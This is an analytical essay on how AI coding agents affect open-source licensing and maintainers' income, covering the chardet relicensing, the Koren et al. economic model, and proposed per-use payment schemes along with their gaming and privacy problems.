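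The licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and Blanchard said in 2021 that he would change it if he could. On 2 March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the MIT License, after Anthropic's Claude had rewritten the code from scratch. The new version kept the old name and interface, so existing programs could switch without changes. Two days later Pilgrim objected publicly that Blanchard had no right to change the licence.

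*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute. Pilgrim argued that anyone who modifies LGPL code must release the result under the LGPL, and that a "complete rewrite" by people who knew the old code well didn't change this. Blanchard replied that he had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He said he had reviewed and tested every part, though he hadn't written the code by hand.

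Pilgrim objected that this wasn't a clean-room rewrite, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new program. The separation is a way to prove that nobody copied, but copyright law doesn't require it. Blanchard made the same point, calling it "a means to an end".

His evidence came from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of code. Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy* reports that the new version shared less than 1.3% with any earlier release, and ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* gives the average as 0.04%. These figures make word-for-word copying very unlikely, but they don't settle whether the new version is derived from the old one. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, and most people would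 still regard it as derived from the original.

Corbet reports that the programmer Simon Willison found that Claude, too, had accessed the LGPL source at one point. Corbet also thinks Claude's training data surely included earlier versions. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, thinks the AI can act as a neutral party between the people who know the old code and the new program. That description fits poorly if the model has memorised the library, though nobody appears to have shown that Claude had.

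Blanchard and Claude both had access to the original, so a court would look for protected expression that survived in the new version. Shared behaviour isn't enough, and the shared interface probably wouldn't be either after *Google v. Oracle*, where copying an interface so that programmers could keep using it was fair use. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Richard Fontana, a co-author of LGPL version 3, that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified surviving expression or offered another workable theory of violation. Meeker thinks this is probably right.

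On the known facts, Blanchard has the better legal case. Pilgrim's claim relies on copyright law, which weakens it in the same way as the case for applying the GPL to models. If the new version keeps nothing protected from the old one, it isn't a modification in the licence's sense. No lawsuit appears to have been reported.

Blanchard's choice of name is easier to criticise. ShiftMag argues that he should have started a separate project because he called the code independent of chardet but shipped it as chardet's next version. Users who upgraded got a different program under a different licence. Meeker is more forgiving because, after so many years, the name may owe as much to Blanchard as to Pilgrim.

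### What cheap rewriting does to copyleft

Programmers could always write their own version of a copyleft library, and the GNU Project began by writing its own version of Unix, a proprietary operating system. Programmers seldom did this just to avoid a licence because it took too much work. With a coding model, rewriting a small library can take hours or days. Corbet expected more people to try it if the chardet change stood, and warned that other software licences would be at risk too. In early 2026, a website called Malus offered clean-room rewrites of copyleft software, partly as a joke.

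Meeker doubts that this will kill copyleft quickly. She argues that a company that rewrites a library has to fix its bugs and security holes from then on, which usually costs more than complying with the licence. In *Malus*, she adds that people have predicted the death of copyleft many times. Her cost argument is strong for software like the Linux kernel, which thousands of people change constantly, but much weaker for a small, stable library. It didn't apply to chardet, because Blanchard, who did the rewrite, was already the maintainer. The release notes also reported that the new version was more accurate and about thirty times faster, so Blanchard had reasons beyond the licence.

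### Whether anyone owns generated code

Copyleft depends on copyright because authors can insist on terms only when others need their permission. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), by Free Software Foundation Europe, a separate organisation from the FSF, explains that code written by a model with no human author is in the public domain. Nobody can attach a licence to it, copyleft or otherwise.

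The US Copyright Office reaffirmed in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and it doesn't consider prompts alone enough to make someone an author. In a 2024 survey by the Council of the EU, member states took a similar view: copyright doesn't protect works generated entirely by a model, but it may protect works to which a person made a significant creative contribution. The UK and Ireland are exceptions because their statutes provide for computer-generated works. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an AI copyright case in March 2026, as a post by Software Freedom Conservancy noted.

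People who edit or arrange a model's output can own what they add. In *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a Creative Commons presentation, Hollich (2026) mentions *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, the first AI-assisted image to receive US copyright protection, and stresses that a licence covers only a person's own contribution. Blanchard's design choices for chardet are mostly ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, but he could own any code he rewrote himself. He later moved chardet from the MIT License to 0BSD, which doesn't require a notice, so that less would depend on what he owns.

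If no one owns generated code, permissive projects lose little, because their licenses require only a notice. A GPL project could lose much more. A company could copy a module written entirely by a model into a closed product, and the maintainers could not use the GPL to stop it. They could still enforce the license on the parts people wrote, but only if they could show which parts those were.

Even if nobody owns a generated module, the author of a GPL function can still enforce the licence if the module contains a close copy of that function. The uncertainty over ownership also works against people who rewrite software to escape copyleft. If nobody owns their version, copyleft authors may take it, add their own improvements and release those under the GPL.

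## Whether AI coding tools reduce maintainers' income

Copyleft authors ask for code in return for code, whereas proposals to charge AI companies by use rest on the economic claim that coding tools deprive maintainers of rewards they used to get when people adopted their work. This loss doesn't depend on copying. If an agent adds an MIT-licensed library to a program and keeps the notice, it complies with the licence, but the maintainer may still lose a customer who would once have visited the project's website.

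*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case that AI coding tools reduce maintainers' income. In vibe coding, a user describes a program to an AI agent, which writes the code and chooses which open-source packages to build on. The user may never learn which ones it chose. The paper, by four economists, presents a mathematical model and a few sets of figures that bear on it. It states the model's assumptions clearly, but the evidence is much weaker than the title suggests.

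### How the model works

1. A developer pays to build a package before knowing how good it will be.
2. Once the quality is clear, the developer decides whether to publish. Publishing has a second cost, for packaging, documentation and upkeep, so it pays only if enough people will use the package.
3. Users choose among the published packages and favour the better ones.
4. Each user either works with the chosen package directly or leaves that to an AI agent.
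5. The developer gets a reward for each user, which may be money, reputation or a job offer. Under what the paper calls the traditional business model, only direct users bring any reward.

For the third step, the probability that a user picks package *k* is

Pr(*k*) = *q*ₖ^σ / (the sum of *q*^σ over all published packages),

where *q* is a package's quality and σ measures how readily users swap one package for another. Koren and colleagues set σ at about 1.5. Suppose there are three date libraries, two of quality 1 and one of quality 4. Since 4^1.5 is 8, the best library gets 8 users in 10 and the others get one each.

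The share of users who go through AI, *v*, follows a similar formula:

*v* = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ).

Here ζ is how productive it is to use a package through AI compared with using it directly, and θ is how strongly users respond to the difference. If the two are equally productive, half of users choose AI. With θ at 3, one of the paper's preferred values, 70% of users choose AI when it is a third more productive.

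Developers build new packages out of existing ones, so by making packages easier to use, AI also lowers the cost of building them. When *v* is 70%, the cost falls by about 12%. But developers' reward per user falls by 70%, and many stop. That leaves fewer packages to build with, which raises the cost again. Once the market settles, building a package costs 16% more than it did originally.

Koren and colleagues compare this with a case in which only professional developers use AI, while everyone else still deals with projects directly. The table uses the paper's formulas and preferred values for both cases, with *v* at 70%.

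| Change from a world without AI | Only professionals use AI | Everyone uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The favourable case assumes that professionals who adopt AI will still bring maintainers as much attention as before. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the "consumer" in their model is often a programmer assembling packages for a particular job. If those programmers stop reading documentation, the first column no longer applies.

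In the second column, total income and the number of published packages both fall by 70%, so income per package stays the same and the maintainers who remain are no poorer on average. The people who lose are those who quit or never start, and users, who have fewer packages to choose from.

The model also holds the number of users constant, so use through AI rises only because direct use falls. If AI brought in enough new users, maintainers could keep as many direct users as before, but at a 70% AI share total use would have to more than triple. So far there is little sign of such growth for finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces and no increase in total usage.

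### The 84% threshold

Koren and colleagues also calculate that AI-mediated users would have to bring in at least 84% of what direct users bring in for people to go on starting as many projects as before. If 70% of users bring in 84% and the rest bring in the full amount, the average reward falls by 11%, the largest loss that cheaper development can make up for.

The result assumes that all of a maintainer's income depends on use, and it relies on values of σ and θ for which there is little direct evidence. The authors found no estimate of σ for open-source packages, so they used one from a study of American video-game consoles between 1994 and 2002. They based θ on experiments in which coding assistants raised productivity by 26% to 56%. The next table shows what the paper's formula gives when only one assumption changes.

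| Assumption | What an AI-mediated user must bring in, relative to a direct user |
|---|---|
| The paper's example | 84% |
| AI accounts for 30% of use | 88% |
| AI accounts for 90% of use | 77% |
| Users switch more readily between AI and direct use (θ = 4) | 88% |
| Existing software counts for twice as much in building new software | 72% |
| Half of maintainers' income doesn't depend on use | 68% of the half that does |

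Demirer and colleagues report that large gains on individual coding tasks only partly carry over to releases, because people still have to do other work that AI doesn't speed up as much. If building a package therefore gets less than 12% cheaper, the savings offset less of a fall in rewards, which raises the threshold.

Meeting the threshold would keep up the number of projects people start. By the same equations and values, users would be as well off as before AI even if AI-mediated users brought in only about 35% of what direct users do, because easier use would make up for the smaller choice of packages. Someone who thinks open source had too few contributors even before AI will still want the higher figure. According to the paper, too few developers publish because they receive only a small part of the value they create.

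### Tailwind and Stack Overflow

The clearest case of lost income is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, sells ready-made page designs and gets customers through the toolkit's documentation. Koren and colleagues quote the company's founder, Adam Wathan, who reported in January 2026 that traffic to the documentation was about 40% lower than in early 2023, although Tailwind was "more popular than ever". Revenue was down nearly 80%. Weekly downloads had kept rising, while public questions about Tailwind had become less common.

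Revenue fell by twice as much as traffic. If both figures start from the same date, the company was earning about a third as much per visit as before, so losing visitors can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that AI coding tools produce page designs on request, so even people who read the documentation have less reason to buy one. The model leaves out this competition with the paid product. The competition also makes it harder to say how much of Tailwind's loss a fee for using the free toolkit should replace.

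Activity has fallen much more on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Koren and colleagues cite research that compared it with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and attributed a 25% drop within six months to the chatbot. Learner reports in *Someone else's code* (*FT Weekend Magazine*) that the number of questions asked per month fell from more than 100,000 just before ChatGPT's release in 2022 to fewer than 1,500 in June 2026.

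This is good evidence that programmers now ask machines instead of each other, but weak evidence about income. Stack Overflow doesn't pay maintainers, and some may be glad to get fewer questions from beginners. The losses fall on people who found consulting clients by answering questions in public or who sell teaching. Josh Comeau, who sells web-development courses, told Learner that a new course in 2026 drew only a third as many enrolments as his earlier launches.

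### Which packages the models choose

Learner also reports a newer result from Koren's team that is not in the January 2026 version of the paper. In experiments with six coding models, packages that the models recommended often saw large increases in downloads, but not in the engagement that normally sustains maintainers. This comes closer to testing the central assumption of the paper's model than the Tailwind and Stack Overflow figures do. However, Learner doesn't give the size of either effect, name the coding models or describe how the experiments worked. A coding model may recommend a package because it is already growing, so the experiments would have to separate existing growth from growth that the recommendation caused.

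Use of public code was very uneven long before coding models. Koren and colleagues count about 125 million repositories on GitHub, of which 10.3 million have ever received a star. Of 13.4 million JavaScript projects, about 840,000 became packages that others could install, and fewer than 393,000 were ever used as a dependency by another project.

In *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, Batikas (2026) tested whether AI makes this more uneven. GitHub Copilot supported the programming language Python but not R, and in October 2021 the number of people with access jumped from under 5,000 to about 100,000 in a month. Batikas compared the Python and R versions of 1,351 packages over 36 months. After the jump, downloads of the Python versions rose 10.3% relative to the R versions, and forks rose 2.6%. The number of new projects built on a package each month rose only for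 the quarter of packages that other projects already used most.

Overall, the Python market lost variety equivalent to about 28 packages out of 961, or 3%. A comparison of Rust and Haskell gave a similar result. When Batikas asked models like Copilot's to complete lines that import a package, the models suggested packages from the most-used quarter 2.33 times as often.

A 3% loss of variety is small, but it came from a tool that only completed lines, and programmers still chose which packages to use. Batikas therefore treats 3% as a lower bound on the loss from agents, which write the dependency list themselves. The study measured use, not income, but it suggests that a fee per use would favour packages that were already popular, and that downloads can rise without more projects depending on a maintainer's work.

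### Whether supply is falling

The model predicts fewer published packages in the long run, but for now people are publishing more. Socket's *AI has taken over open source* (2026) estimates that AI is more than doubling the monthly number of new packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Socket, which sells security tools for open-source dependencies, estimated AI's share by checking packages' README files for em dashes. More than 30% of recent packages had them, compared with the roughly 5% the company would expect from human authors. The test is crude, but such a large jump is hard to explain without AI.

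Even in the paper's favourable case, people start more projects but publish the same number. The model holds the cost of publishing constant, but an agent can now write the documentation and prepare the release. In the paper's formula, halving that cost doubles the number of published packages if the reward per user stays the same. The formula also implies that the extra packages are worse than the ones people would have published before.

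Upkeep, which is part of the same cost in the model, may be getting harder. Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a tool that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices. About a fifth of the security reports it received in 2025 were AI-generated and worthless, and in January 2026 he ended the programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws. Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing tool tldraw, stopped accepting outside contributions the same month. A maintainer with a steady income can therefore still be worse off, and better registry figures would not show it.

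### The argument that open source is not a business

Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that Tailwind's problem is real and matches the paper's prediction, but objects to the paper's title. Whitacre, who worked for Sentry at the time, describes open source as a way for a community to develop software, not a business model. On this view, Tailwind Labs is a business that subsidises an open-source project, and the failure of one such business does not mean the death of open source. Whitacre points to OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger built by vibe coding. It became the 14th most popular project on GitHub within three months, and Steinberger put it into a foundation instead of making a business of it.

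Koren and colleagues count reputation and job opportunities in their reward per user, so they don't quite claim that all open source depends on sales, which is the claim the reply rebuts. Koren told Learner that there might not be much money involved, "but every developer wants their package to be popular." Learner's own experience fits this, since a free project that traced the paths of rivers drew a large audience and helped Learner get a job at the *Financial Times*.

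OpenClaw is also an unusual test, because people choose it by name and talk about it, whereas an agent may install a date library that its user never hears of. Koren and colleagues concede that their model doesn't distinguish between these kinds of project, and that some kinds may gain while others lose.

Whitacre's argument is strongest for maintainers who write software because they need it themselves. They would keep writing it even if nobody else used it. The model leaves them out because it assumes developers gain only when other people use their software.

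### Income from companies

Much of the money in open source doesn't depend on who reads the documentation. The cloud company Vercel, for example, has employed Rich Harris, creator of the web framework Svelte, since 2021. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work. By their formula, if people using projects through AI tools brought in no income, as many projects would still be started as before, as long as at least 84% of income came from such sources. They consider this funding substantial but well below 84% in many parts of open source. They suggest increasing grants, sponsorship and income from sources such as enterprise licences, and giving maintainers a share of AI platforms' subscription revenue.

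Companies that sell services around open-source code are mostly optimistic about AI. In a Linux Foundation survey published in November 2026 and described in Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026), 72% of 225 founders and leaders of such companies said AI had been good for them on balance, and 8% said it had been bad. The companies earn money from support and services (63%), from running the software for customers in the cloud (49%) and from selling extra features on top of a free core (43%), and most combine at least two of these. None of these revenue sources depends on documentation visits as directly as Tailwind's sales did.

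The survey is weaker evidence about maintainers. It covers companies still in business, and the benefit they named most often was higher internal productivity (73%). Only 39% mentioned new ways to make money. Its sponsors included AWS and Red Hat, which sell services based on open-source software.

Bleasel (2026) argues in *The value of open source* that open-source code was always free to copy, so its value had to come from trust, the freedom to fix it, the community, a hosted version and the people who understand the problem. This could explain the companies' confidence. In the survey, 57% of them named brand recognition and trust as what sets them apart, which supports at least the point about trust.

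A company that earned its reputation when people still read documentation can keep selling support and hosting, but a new project has to earn one while agents choose many of the packages. The models Batikas tested favoured packages that were already widely used. This lends some support to a worry reported in 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue*, that nobody will be left to build a successor to Linux if the people who run small projects quit.

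## Fees each time code contributes to an output

A per-output fee would charge an AI company each time a work contributes to something a model generates. Payments would rise as more people use a library through AI, the same change that Koren and colleagues expect to reduce its maintainer's income. A per-crawl fee covers only one fetch of a file, however often a model uses it afterwards.

No AI company appears to pay code authors per output. The closest existing arrangement is a free subscription for open-source maintainers. Willison (2026) reports in *Codex for Open Source* that in February Anthropic offered six months of Claude Max to maintainers of projects with at least 5,000 stars or a million npm downloads, and that OpenAI followed in March with six months of ChatGPT Pro. Each offer is worth $1,200, and neither depends on how often a model uses the maintainer's code.

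A scheme that paid by use would need rules on what counts as a use, who records it, what it costs, how to split the money and who can refuse. Most of the other rules depend on what counts as a use. Suppose an agent builds a booking system that reads dates. The agent may reproduce a function from a date library, open one of the library's files while working, install the whole library as a package, or write a new function using what it learned from the library in training.

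### Matches in the output

GitHub's code referencing already records some matches between Copilot's suggestions and public code, so a company could use its existing tools to start charging for matches. The income would be small because matches are rare and many involve code too ordinary for anyone to own.

A model can also change the names in a function it has memorised, which defeats tools that look for identical text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that handles renaming better. It uses a small model to convert a code fragment into a list of numbers, then finds the 100 stored snippets with the most similar lists. It ranks those snippets by comparing fingerprints, which are codes computed from short runs of characters.

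They tested the tool on fragments of The Stack v2, half of them with some names replaced at random, in a collection of 100,000 snippets. The score is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. For fragments of 60 tokens, or about six lines, the tool scored 89.6%. OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, scored 44.3%, though on a slightly harder test in which every fragment went through the renaming step. At seven tokens, the tool scored 10.5% and OLMoTrace scored 26.1%.

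These fragments came from real files, so the test measures how well the search works, not how often models copy. The method also needs a searchable copy of the training data, which most companies keep secret. Gurioli and colleagues stress that finding a similar file doesn't prove that the model memorised it. If 300 projects contain the same function, the scheme needs a rule for choosing whom to pay. Paying the owner of the oldest known copy would be simple, but people can easily fake the dates in a repository's history.

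### Files an agent reads

Reads are the easiest use to log, and the agent's software can also pay for them immediately. Cloudflare's *Pay from coding tools* provides code that lets a coding tool respond to a "Payment Required" reply by paying and retrying the request. The money comes from a digital wallet that the tool's user sets up, so the programmer pays rather than the AI company.

An agent may read twenty files to find the one it uses. A fee for every file read is easy to calculate, but it also charges for the search. Charging only for the file used requires someone to decide which file that was.

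Many reads never reach the author's server either, because once the agent has installed the date library, it can repeatedly open the copy in the user's project folder. Only the company that makes the agent could count those reads, and a log of the files the agent opened would also list the user's private files.

### Packages in the finished project

Most projects include a file that lists the packages they depend on, and an agent that adds a package also adds it to the list. Koren and colleagues point out that coding assistants therefore already have a record of the packages they import. They argue that collecting audited data on package use would be cheap compared with running the model and would intrude very little on privacy.

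Basing fees on packages avoids the arguments over copying, because the fee doesn't depend on whether the model memorised anything or whether copyright protects the code. It also pays maintainers for the kind of use that loses them customers in the Koren model. But it pays nothing to someone whose code reaches users as a copied function or a worked example.

Counting projects makes more sense than counting downloads, because automated build systems may reinstall the same packages on every run. The scheme must also specify whether a package's dependencies earn the same fee as the package itself, for example when the date library relies on a time-zone library that the user has never heard of.

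### Influence on the model's weights

Much of what a coding model writes is neither a close copy nor based on a file it has just opened. Paying authors for that output would require estimating how much each training file influenced it, which is called training-data attribution.

The best-known methods, influence functions, estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed one training example and trained the model again. Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once per file, so the methods rely on gradients. The gradient for a piece of text records how a small change in each weight would affect the model's penalty on that text. If a training file and an output have similar gradients, training on the file probably made the output more likely. The score is

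influence = *g*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(file),

where *g* is a gradient and *H* describes how sharply the penalty curves around the finished weights. The simplest method leaves *H* out. In a model with two weights, suppose the output's gradient is (2, 1). A file with gradient (1, 1) scores 2×1 + 1×1 = 3, and a file with gradient (1, −2) scores 0. Real models have billions of weights, so researchers have to compress the gradients and approximate *H*.

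In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores go to the files that contributed to an output. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught it. They then measured what share of the ten training sentences that each method ranked highest contained the pattern or fact. The best result was 86% for one grammatical pattern, 30% for another, and 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were related, such as those about only one of the two things that a fact connects. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation.

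Attribution is harder when many training documents contain the same information, which matters for code because programmers copy so much of it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in fifty differently worded documents. A plain word search did well throughout, because the made-up names were easy to match.

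Part of the failure comes from the training penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token. The penalty's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it keeps 75% of its strength at a probability of 0.25 but only 0.1% at 0.999. Since a model gives nearly full probability to every token in code it has memorised, a standard method can give that code very low scores. Yu and colleagues used a penalty whose gradient doesn't shrink this way, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

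Even a perfect estimate of influence might not be a fair basis for payment. If 300 projects contain much the same date function, removing any one of them would hardly change the model. Each therefore has almost no influence by this definition, although the model learned to parse dates from them collectively. However accurate the measurement, the scheme's designers have to choose how to divide the credit among them.

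AI companies could also lower the scores without breaking any rule, as Keating, Torp and colleagues showed in *FU-AUTHOR* (2026). They trained a small model on twenty books, treating fifteen as works that required payment to their authors and five as free. An independent party divided each dollar according to attribution scores, and the fifteen authors received 72 cents. The developer then trained the model further on the fifteen books and made it partly unlearn the free ones. Because the model now predicted the fifteen books better, the gradients for those books shrank and attribution shifted to the free books.

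The authors' share fell to 26 cents under TRAK and to 60 cents under another method, LoGra. An AI judge could tell more easily than before which book the model's text resembled, so the model had kept the authors' styles. The manipulation lowered the model's accuracy in predicting the next token of the paid books from 68% to 48%, a drop that a company would not accept in a product. Extra training on the paid books alone lowered accuracy less, to 61%, but cut the authors' pay by only 7% to 9%.

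No one has shown that attribution works at the size of a commercial model. *STRIDE* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 1.38 billion weights and 18.2 billion training tokens. Two rival methods were too slow to finish at that size. TracIn, another rival, did finish, but its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.11 with the measured ones, where 1 would be perfect. The largest StarCoder2 model has eleven times as many weights and trained on more than 200 times as many tokens, counting repeated passes over its data. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that reduces the engineering work, so larger tests may follow.

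*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which concerns image generators, warns that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes that, in music, the form of each creator's contract should depend on how accurately the AI company can trace outputs to that creator's work. By that standard, code authors should not yet accept contracts that pay by influence.

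| Unit | Who could record it | Possible today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match in the output | The AI company, or anyone with the output and an index of public code | Partly | Rare, and the original author may be unclear |
| File read by an agent | The AI company, or the server if the agent fetches the file | Yes | Reading a file doesn't mean using it |
| Package installed | The AI company, or partly the package registry | Yes | Pays nothing for code outside packages |
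| Influence on the weights | Someone with the weights and the training data | No | Unreliable, and the company can shift the scores |

### The royalty in Really Simple Licensing

The file format described earlier for stating crawl fees can also state a royalty per output. The *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (RSL Technical Steering Committee, 2025) defines a payment type called "use", which is due each time the content "contributes to an AI-generated output". The owner can name a price and currency. The specification includes software code in its definition of an asset, so a project could publish such terms for its own site.

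The owner can also require reports of each use. An AI company that can't send them must treat the use as unlicensed. But the specification doesn't explain how to tell whether something contributed to an output. A page the model fetched to answer a question seems clearly to count. For a page used only in training, the owner and the company would have to agree on a test, and attribution research hasn't yet produced a good one.

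The RSL Collective is a non-profit that launched with the RSL standard to license its members' work collectively, according to MediaPost's *Real Simple Justice*. The collective's *Fair Compensation for Publishers and Creators* says membership is free and promises members pay-per-use royalties and a right to negotiate together. The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki compares the collective to ASCAP and SOCAN, which collect royalties for songwriters.

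The royalty depends on AI companies agreeing to pay it. The featured supporters on RSL's home page include Reddit, Yahoo, Cloudflare and several publishers, but no leading model developer. An open-source project has even less leverage than a newspaper, because its licence already lets AI companies copy the code for free. The specification's "contribution" type suits such projects better. It lets a project request a good-faith payment, or help in kind, towards maintaining the work, and such a request doesn't contradict an MIT licence.

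### What publishers receive

Some AI companies already share revenue with publishers. Perplexity promised publishers 80% of the subscription income from Comet Plus, from a pool of $42.5 million, according to McAfee's *How AI and publishers can finally strike a fair deal*. McAfee works for Supertab, a payments company with an interest in such schemes. ProRata shows advertisements beside its AI answers and gives half the revenue from each query to the publishers whose content contributed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026).

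These companies can link payments to articles because their software retrieves articles to answer questions, so it has a list of its sources. A coding agent has a similar list of the files it has read and the packages it has installed. But publishers can put new articles behind a paywall, while maintainers of open-source code have nothing comparable to withhold.

Documentation may be easier to sell. Holscher's *AI search should sustain open source, not just index it* suggested that AI companies pay to search the documentation of open-source projects, as OpenAI had agreed to do with news publishers. Holscher works on Read the Docs, which hosts such documentation, and wanted to share the money with the projects. AI companies need current documentation because software keeps changing, but Holscher accepted that open licences already let them train on it without paying. Earlier tests with advertising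 had also shown that a project needs a lot of traffic to earn significant money, and a fee per search would probably have the same problem.

### A pooled share for open source

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which each AI company would set aside part of its subscription revenue and divide it among maintainers according to how often its agents load their packages. The price per use would be the amount set aside divided by the number of loads, so no one would have to set it.

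With a pool, an AI company pays the same total whichever packages its agent picks. If packages charge individually, and the date library costs a tenth of a cent per use while a rival is free, the company saves money by having its agent choose the rival. Programmers have behaved this way for years. *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (2026) describes how Facebook dropped an unpopular licence for React, a toolkit for building interfaces, within weeks of a backlash in 2017. After Elastic restricted its search software in 2021, Amazon released a free version, and Elastic returned to an open-source licence in 2024.

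The idea is modeled on music services. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) cites an estimate that these services pass on 65–70% of their revenue to rights holders. An AI company would resist anything close to that, since it also has to pay for the computing behind every answer. Whitacre points out that many artists dislike Spotify anyway. He had earlier proposed a similar scheme, in which the invoices of large cloud companies would include a charge for open source, and spoke to a couple of candidates. Koren and colleagues write that the remaining obstacles are "coordination and will", and Whitacre learned from those conversations how hard both are to get.

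Sharing AI revenue with creators could end some creators' own sales, according to a mathematical model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026). In the model, a platform sells creators' works alongside an AI trained on them, as some stock-photo sites do. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to let the weaker creator keep making sales, because otherwise she leaves and takes her data with her. If it must share its AI revenue, she stays for that income, and the platform raises the price of creators' works until she sells nothing. Overall, creators end up better off and customers worse off.

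That mechanism doesn't carry over directly to open source. The platform holds back in the first case because the creator can withdraw her work, but nobody can withdraw code already released under the MIT License. Maintainers would only gain the extra income. Still, the result is a reminder that paying people for their data doesn't preserve the market for their work. Tailwind Labs could receive monthly payments from the pool and still lose its remaining customers for page designs.

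### What the schemes would pay

Suppose a company pays $0.001 for every suggestion that matches existing code. Its model makes a million suggestions a day, and 1% of them match, which is GitHub's stated upper limit for typical use. The fee raises $10 a day, or $3,650 a year, for all authors combined. If the matches are like those in GitHub's 2021 trial, about 9% are distinctive passages, whose authors would share 87 cents a day.

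If a company with ten million subscribers at $20 a month put 5% of its revenue into a pool, it would raise $10 million a month. With the same subscribers each receiving 100 suggestions a day, the match fee would bring in about $300,000 a month, or 3% as much.

Koren and colleagues counted 392,828 JavaScript packages that at least one other project used. The table shows the monthly payments if the pool went only to those packages, under three ways of dividing it.

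| How payments fall with rank | Most-used package | Thousandth | Median | Share going to the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | $25 | $25 | $25 | 0.3% |
| In proportion to 1/√rank | $7,987 | $253 | $18 | 5% |
| In proportion to 1/rank | $743,000 | $743 | $3.78 | 56% |

The shape of the curve therefore matters as much as the size of the pool. The paper's figures on GitHub stars are consistent with both unequal rows. The number of stars falls almost in proportion to 1/rank across all repositories with stars, but roughly in proportion to 1/√rank among the most popular ones. Stars measure attention, and Koren and colleagues find that use is more concentrated than attention, which makes the bottom row more plausible.

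In that row, about 7,400 packages, fewer than one in fifty, earn $100 a month or more. Transfer fees could take much of the median package's $3.78, so the scheme would probably set a minimum payment and carry small balances forward. The calculation leaves out Python and every other language, which would have to share the same money.

The pool would raise $120 million a year, less than 2% of the $7.7 billion that organisations already contribute to open source. It could still matter a lot to a maintainer ranked in the hundreds, who would receive thousands of dollars a month in the bottom row. Nobody can calculate whether the pool would meet the 84% threshold from the previous section, because there are no good figures for how much a direct user brings in.

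### Gaming

Any payment per use rewards people for creating fake uses. An equal division is the easiest to abuse because each package earns $25 a month, and using an agent to publish a trivial package and a second project that depends on it costs almost nothing.

Payments in proportion to use are vulnerable to the kind of fraud found on music services. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025) cites the case of a North Carolina musician whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with streaming fraud aided by AI. Suppose ten million subscribers each load 50 packages a month, so the $10 million pool pays two cents a load. Someone who buys one $20 subscription and has an agent load their own package 10,000 times would collect $200.

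The company can prevent this by dividing each subscriber's contribution only among the packages that subscriber used. The fraudster's account puts $1 into the pool, so it can never generate more than $1 in payments. Music services have considered the same change, called user-centric payment.

A scheme that pays each package a share doesn't stop a maintainer from splitting one library into ten packages that always install together and collecting ten shares. The scheme could count all packages with the same owner as one, although owners can open more accounts. A human review of the few thousand packages that earn most of the money would catch the worst cases, and the fee pool could cover the cost.

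AI companies could also influence the counts to their advantage. If the pool is fixed, they can't reduce the total by steering their agents, but a company that publishes its own packages could have its agents recommend them and recover part of its money. Auditors would therefore need to check what the agents recommend as well as the counts.

### Privacy

A project's package list can reveal a lot about it. A bank might want to hide that it has started using a particular fraud-detection library, and an attacker would like to know who still uses a version with a security flaw. Koren and colleagues' claim that package logs barely intrude on privacy holds only if the details stay inside the AI company, which usually has them already.

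The detailed usage data can stay with the company. To divide the pool, the company needs to publish only one monthly total per package, and it can leave out packages with very few users. The RSL specification likewise lets an owner ask for reports at a "minimal" privacy level. But maintainers can check less when the company discloses less. The usual compromise is an independent auditor with access to the full logs, who must also be paid.

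### Small developers

A fee could make coding tools more expensive for people who earn little from their software. If the company passed on the whole 5%, a $20 subscription would cost $21, which few professionals would notice. A fee for each file read could cost much more. At a tenth of a cent per file, an agent that opens 500 files would add 50 cents to a single task, and a student who runs several such tasks a day would soon pay more in fees than for the subscription.

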